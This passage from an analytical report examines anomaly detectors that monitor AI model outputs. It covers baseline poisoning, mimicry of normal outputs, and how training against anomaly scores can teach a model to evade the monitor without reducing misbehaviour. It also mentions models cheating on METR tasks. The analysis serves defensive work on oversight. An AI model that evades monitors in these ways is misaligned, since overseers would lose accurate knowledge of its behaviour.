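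Rubinstein and colleagues point out that a detector cannot easily distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. They had to test slow poisoning on simulated traffic because real traffic changed too much for the original detector to work consistently from week to week. Separate tools can detect drift, but not whether it is harmless, and they may be open to attack too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines this risk for tools that track changes in malicious software.

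### Misbehaviour that resembles normal outputs

An attacker who imitates normal data doesn't need access to the baseline, so a clean reference set doesn't protect against this. Kloft and Laskov call it a mimicry attack and don't analyse it. They assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, following a long-standing rule in computer security that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

Comparing batches can still reveal imitation if it is common, as Blanchard and colleagues' ratio did on the ionosphere data. If a type of output makes up 1% of a clean reference set, and 40% of a new batch is misbehaviour that looks just like it, that type will make up about 40.6% of the new batch. But the comparison cannot identify which outputs of that type are harmful.

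### Training that rewards low scores

Developers may use anomaly scores to improve a model, for example by penalising high scores during training, removing flagged runs from the training data or releasing whichever version raises the fewest alarms. All of these favour low scores, which a model can achieve by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the detector doesn't flag. The model can therefore come to evade the detector without knowing anything about it.

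Suppose 40% of runs are misbehaviour, and the detector flags 60% of these and 5% of normal runs, which is 27% of all runs. The developers remove the flagged runs and train the next model to imitate the rest. Misbehaviour makes up 22% of the remaining runs, and all of it is of kinds the detector missed. If the new model reproduces these runs faithfully, misbehaviour will have fallen by almost half, but alarms will have fallen from 27% to nearly zero. Developers who relied on the alarm rate would therefore overestimate how much the filtering had helped.

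A system optimised against a detector can learn to evade it. The simplest precaution is to avoid using the monitor's scores to train the system or to choose between versions of it. But developers then can't use those scores to remove the misbehaviour the monitor finds. They could use one detector for training and reserve another for monitoring, but this helps less if the two detectors miss the same things, as many of the detectors in the Alice and Bob experiments did.

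### What the defences cost when models change

Poisoning and careless refitting can't affect a reference set that people have checked and then frozen. But each new model's outputs move further away from it. Suppose a detector measures the Mahalanobis distance in 100 dimensions and flags 5% of normal outputs. If a new model's harmless outputs shift by half a standard deviation in every dimension, the detector will flag about half of them.

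The operator then needs a new reference set, which someone has to check. If a reviewer reads 300 random outputs and finds no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the set is misbehaviour. Lowering that limit to 0.1% means reading about 3,000 outputs and again finding none. Even then, a set of 100,000 outputs could contain nearly 100 near-copies of one kind of misbehaviour, more than enough to mislead a detector that compares each output with its ten nearest neighbours. For these detectors, the operator would have to check every item in the set, so a small set is more practical.

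Sometimes checking can't produce a suitable set, as on the METR tasks where every usable attempt involved cheating. Runs by an older model or by people could substitute, but they would also differ from the new model's runs in harmless ways.

**Limits on updating.** An operator can refit the detector less often, keep more old data in each fit, or stop updates when false alarms rise. In Kloft and Laskov's tests, a false-alarm limit of 0.5% was high enough not to disrupt normal operation. They suggest holding new data back, for 24 hours, say, so that the operator can estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector is trained on that data. With AI models, someone would have to read flagged outputs to learn which alarms were false. A new model would probably push the false-alarm rate over the limit on its first day, and the operator would have to decide without the detector's help whether to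 accept the change.

Human reviewers can also audit outputs chosen at random, whatever their anomaly scores. Neither a shifted baseline nor a new model's style affects which outputs they see. An audit of 100 outputs is enough to estimate a misbehaviour rate of 40% to within about 10 percentage points, whether the model produced a thousand outputs or a billion. In the toy example, such an audit would show the company that about 40% of outputs were still bad after the alarms stopped.

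Audits are much worse at catching rare misbehaviour. If 1% of outputs are bad, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Audits also take skilled reviewers' time, especially for long agent runs, because reviewers have to read enough of each run to recognise misbehaviour.
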